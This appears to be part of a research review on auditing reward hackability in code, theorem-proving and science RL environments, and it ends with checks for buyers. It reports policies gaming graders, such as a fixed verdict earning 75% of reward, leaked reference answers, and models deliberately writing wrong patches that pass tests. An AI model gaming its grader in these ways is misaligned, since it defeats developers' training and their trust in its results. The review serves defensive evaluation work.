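In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tasks whose tests accept patches that don't solve the issue. A language model tried to write such patches. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the reference solution on additional inputs, and counted the task as faulty if the two behaved differently.

| Tasks attacked | Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a different patch |
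|---|---|---|
| 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% |
| The same 49, counting only differences on inputs the issue describes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 21.8% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so it doesn't measure the tests alone. It also depends on what counts as an incorrect patch, since a patch can differ from the reference on an unusual input and still be a valid fix. The attacker saw part of the reference solution, which a policy in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

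An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that, for three tasks, the patches labelled wrong were actually correct. An audit that stops once a patch has passed the tests can therefore count correct solutions as faults.

Rajan also examined solutions that developers had already used or released for training. These figures are shares of passing solutions, not of tasks:

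| Training data | Solutions checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Models made all these judgements, and no person labelled the cases. A second model's review put the error rate for SWE-smith between 6.4% and 10.5%. Errors at this rate may do little damage, since the small models in Zhang's experiment lost little from training on leaky tests.

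Finding the faults was cheap. Checking the SWE-smith solutions cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents each, and the whole Open-SWE-Traces audit cost $2.51. Repairing them was less reliable. One run of the repair system on 11 tasks cost $3.60, but the reference solutions failed 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result. In another run, a model judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. Rajan later ran every new test to check it and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the SWE-smith data.

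An AI agent with up to an hour per task failed to get any of 61 graders for scientific problems to accept a wrong answer. Rajan then altered the reference answers in known ways, for example by rescaling them, and found that 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong values.

### Why two audits of one benchmark can disagree

OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct work, while Rajan found tests that accept incorrect work. These results do not conflict, because the two audits sampled differently. OpenAI started with tasks that a model often failed, which would rarely include tasks with lenient tests because the model would pass them. Rajan started with patches that had passed, so the sample could not include correct patches that the tests had rejected.

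The same tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. Suppose a task asks for a function that lists the primes below a given limit. The hidden tests call it `list_primes`, a name that isn't in the instructions, and try only limits up to 9. They would reject a correct function called `primes_below`. They would also accept a `list_primes` that treats 2 and every odd number from 3 upwards as prime, because the first odd number above 1 that isn't prime is 9, which is never below a tested limit.

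This also explains how a carefully repaired benchmark can remain lenient. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests, but their last round of audits relied on reading the materials and studying failed attempts. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 still accepted wrong work. For another 35, the checks did not establish whether the passing patches were correct.

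Even audits that look for the same fault can find very different rates. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found that 8.0% of tasks accepted a deliberately wrong patch. Among 1,344 passing patches from the five leading models that could be checked, only 0.9% were confirmed wrong. Rajan counted a patch only if it visibly broke a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed. TestJack, a separate audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using new tests for requirements that a patch might have missed and keeping only the tests that the reference solution passed. The audits also covered different models and attempts, so the gap can't be attributed to their rules alone.

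### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five theorem-proving benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of them, produced formal evidence of a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or contradictory assumptions.

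Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 would not give an error rate, because many warnings are harmless, one problem can trigger several, and some versions are copies of the same benchmark. Half of the 398 proven faults concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and a solver can cite an axiom without proving it.

The faults change scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two proving models on 20 problems with proven faults that made them impossible, and neither model solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, some statements were easier than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could produce a plausible average score even if the results on many individual problems were wrong.

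A repaired problem set can still have faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 unprovable statements among the 488 problems in miniF2F and provides corrected versions. The checkers still reported eight proven faults in each of two corrected versions.

### Faults that appeared during training

Benchmark audits usually examine a fixed set of tasks. Developers who check their environments during training also see how a policy behaves after many attempts to earn more reward.

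*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments and audited the model's attempts every one to three days. By the end, the company had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 repositories, the environment had revealed some form of the reference answer to the model, often in its feedback or error messages. In 34, it had graded work wrongly or included broken tasks. In 16, a fixed or trivial response could earn much of the reward.

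In one of those 16, giving the same verdict every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that result. Among other fixes, the team based some rewards on Youden's J, which is zero for a policy that always gives the same verdict.

The 305 fixes do not measure vendor quality, since General Reasoning built most of the environments itself and took others from public releases, and many of the fixes addressed crashes rather than grading. Nearly all the public environments also needed work. One collection lacked the solution programs that 982 of its tasks required.

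Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

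Anthropic does not say who built the flagged environments, so the 10% can't be attributed to vendors. It does report that automated monitors correctly flagged some environments, but its human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Does outsourcing lower quality?

There appears to be no published comparison of bought and in-house graders on equal terms. Vendors have an incentive to skimp on checks that buyers can't see, but the faults at General Reasoning show that building environments in-house does not prevent them. The available rates also count different things:

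- *MultiVerse* (2026) describes a benchmark of tool-using tasks that one vendor built and another checked. Of 1,000 delivered tasks, the project left out about 200 because checking was incomplete or had revealed new problems.
- *VADE* (2026) presents an automated system for building professional tasks. At least 76.7% of its 1,000 finished finance tasks needed one or more repairs before delivery.
- *POSEIDON* (2026) describes automatically built scientific environments. Three researchers reviewed 600 that had passed automated checks, and all three approved 95.5% of them.

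These figures do not show that the third set is the best. VADE's high repair rate could reflect stricter checking, and its tasks may be sound after the repairs. The 20% for MultiVerse includes tasks that may have had no faults. The builders of the scientific environments chose their own standard for approval.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Reflection used command-line tasks for agents, some from vendors and some it had generated itself, and put them all through the same checks. It found recurring faults in batches of tasks and worked with vendors to improve theirs. It judged public tasks of this type not good enough. The report doesn't give rejection rates for each source, so it can't show whether the vendors' tasks were better than Reflection's own.

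A laboratory could answer the question with a randomised trial. It would write 400 task specifications and assign half to its own staff and half to several vendors, with the same budget per task for construction and review. The vendors should not know about the trial, since they might take more care than usual if they did. Auditors who don't know where each task came from would then look for both kinds of fault, using the same rules and attacking model for every task.

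With 200 tasks in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 10% and 20%. It would need nearly 700 tasks per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%. These estimates are for independent tasks, so the trial would need to be larger if each vendor tends to repeat its own mistakes.

At the prices Barber and Denain collected, buying 200 tasks would usually cost $40,000 to $400,000. If the audit took two hours per task, as the review of flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro did, checking all 400 would take 800 hours. The laboratory should also train copies of the same policy on each group's tasks, because counting faults does not measure their effect on the result.

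### What to check before accepting a delivery

The easiest check is to run the reference solution and an empty response through the grader. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection required the reference to earn full reward and the empty response to earn none in all five runs of each. Repetition helps expose unreliable graders, but a grader that wrongly rejects the reference one time in five would still pass all five reference runs 33% of the time.

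A buyer can also test a grader with other trivial responses, such as one fixed answer to every question, as Zarov and colleagues recommend. The buyer should run all these tests in its own training system, where memory and time limits may differ from the vendor's. Passing them is only a minimum requirement. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the grader for every task accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty patch, even for the 23 tasks that Rajan's attacker exploited.

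Blind solving can reveal tests that reject correct work. Whenever Dan and colleagues corrected a task after an engineer's review, a second engineer attempted it from the new instructions alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The team kept the correction only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A buyer can do the same with a random sample of tasks. If a solution fails, somebody has to decide whether the solution or the grader is wrong. One solver usually tries only one approach, so a pass does not prove that the grader accepts every valid solution.

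Repeated attempts by a strong model cover more approaches. The buyer should read the failures on tasks that the model rarely solves, since more than half of such problems in OpenAI's first audit had flaws. Reflection discarded tasks that a strong model never solved in a set number of attempts. This saves reviewing time but also removes sound but difficult tasks, which may be what the buyer paid for. About 41% of the often-failed problems in OpenAI's audit had no confirmed flaw.

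Successful attempts also need checking. Reflection had one model look for cheating in them and another try to earn full reward with wrong or incomplete work. It removed every task on which the second model succeeded. Rajan's results suggest repeating this check with each stronger model, and running a supposedly wrong solution alongside the reference solution before concluding that the grader is at fault.

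When the vendor returns a repaired task, the buyer should run the new tests to confirm that they accept the reference solution and reject the wrong solution that prompted the repair. A model's opinion that the problem is gone is not enough, as Rajan's comparison with execution showed. The buyer should also audit some tasks that no earlier check flagged, to estimate how many faults the checks miss. Neither of OpenAI's audits allows that estimate.

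A small training trial can reveal faults that these checks missed. Reflection ran an initial batch of its generated tasks through the whole process, including training, and found time limits that were too short, ambiguous instructions and graders that the policy could exploit. The buyer should score the trial policy with a separate grader and read its highest-scoring attempts. A short trial is unlikely to detect a small loss of accuracy, and it may end before an exploit appears. In the experiment with planted biases that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 50-step trial would have ended too early.
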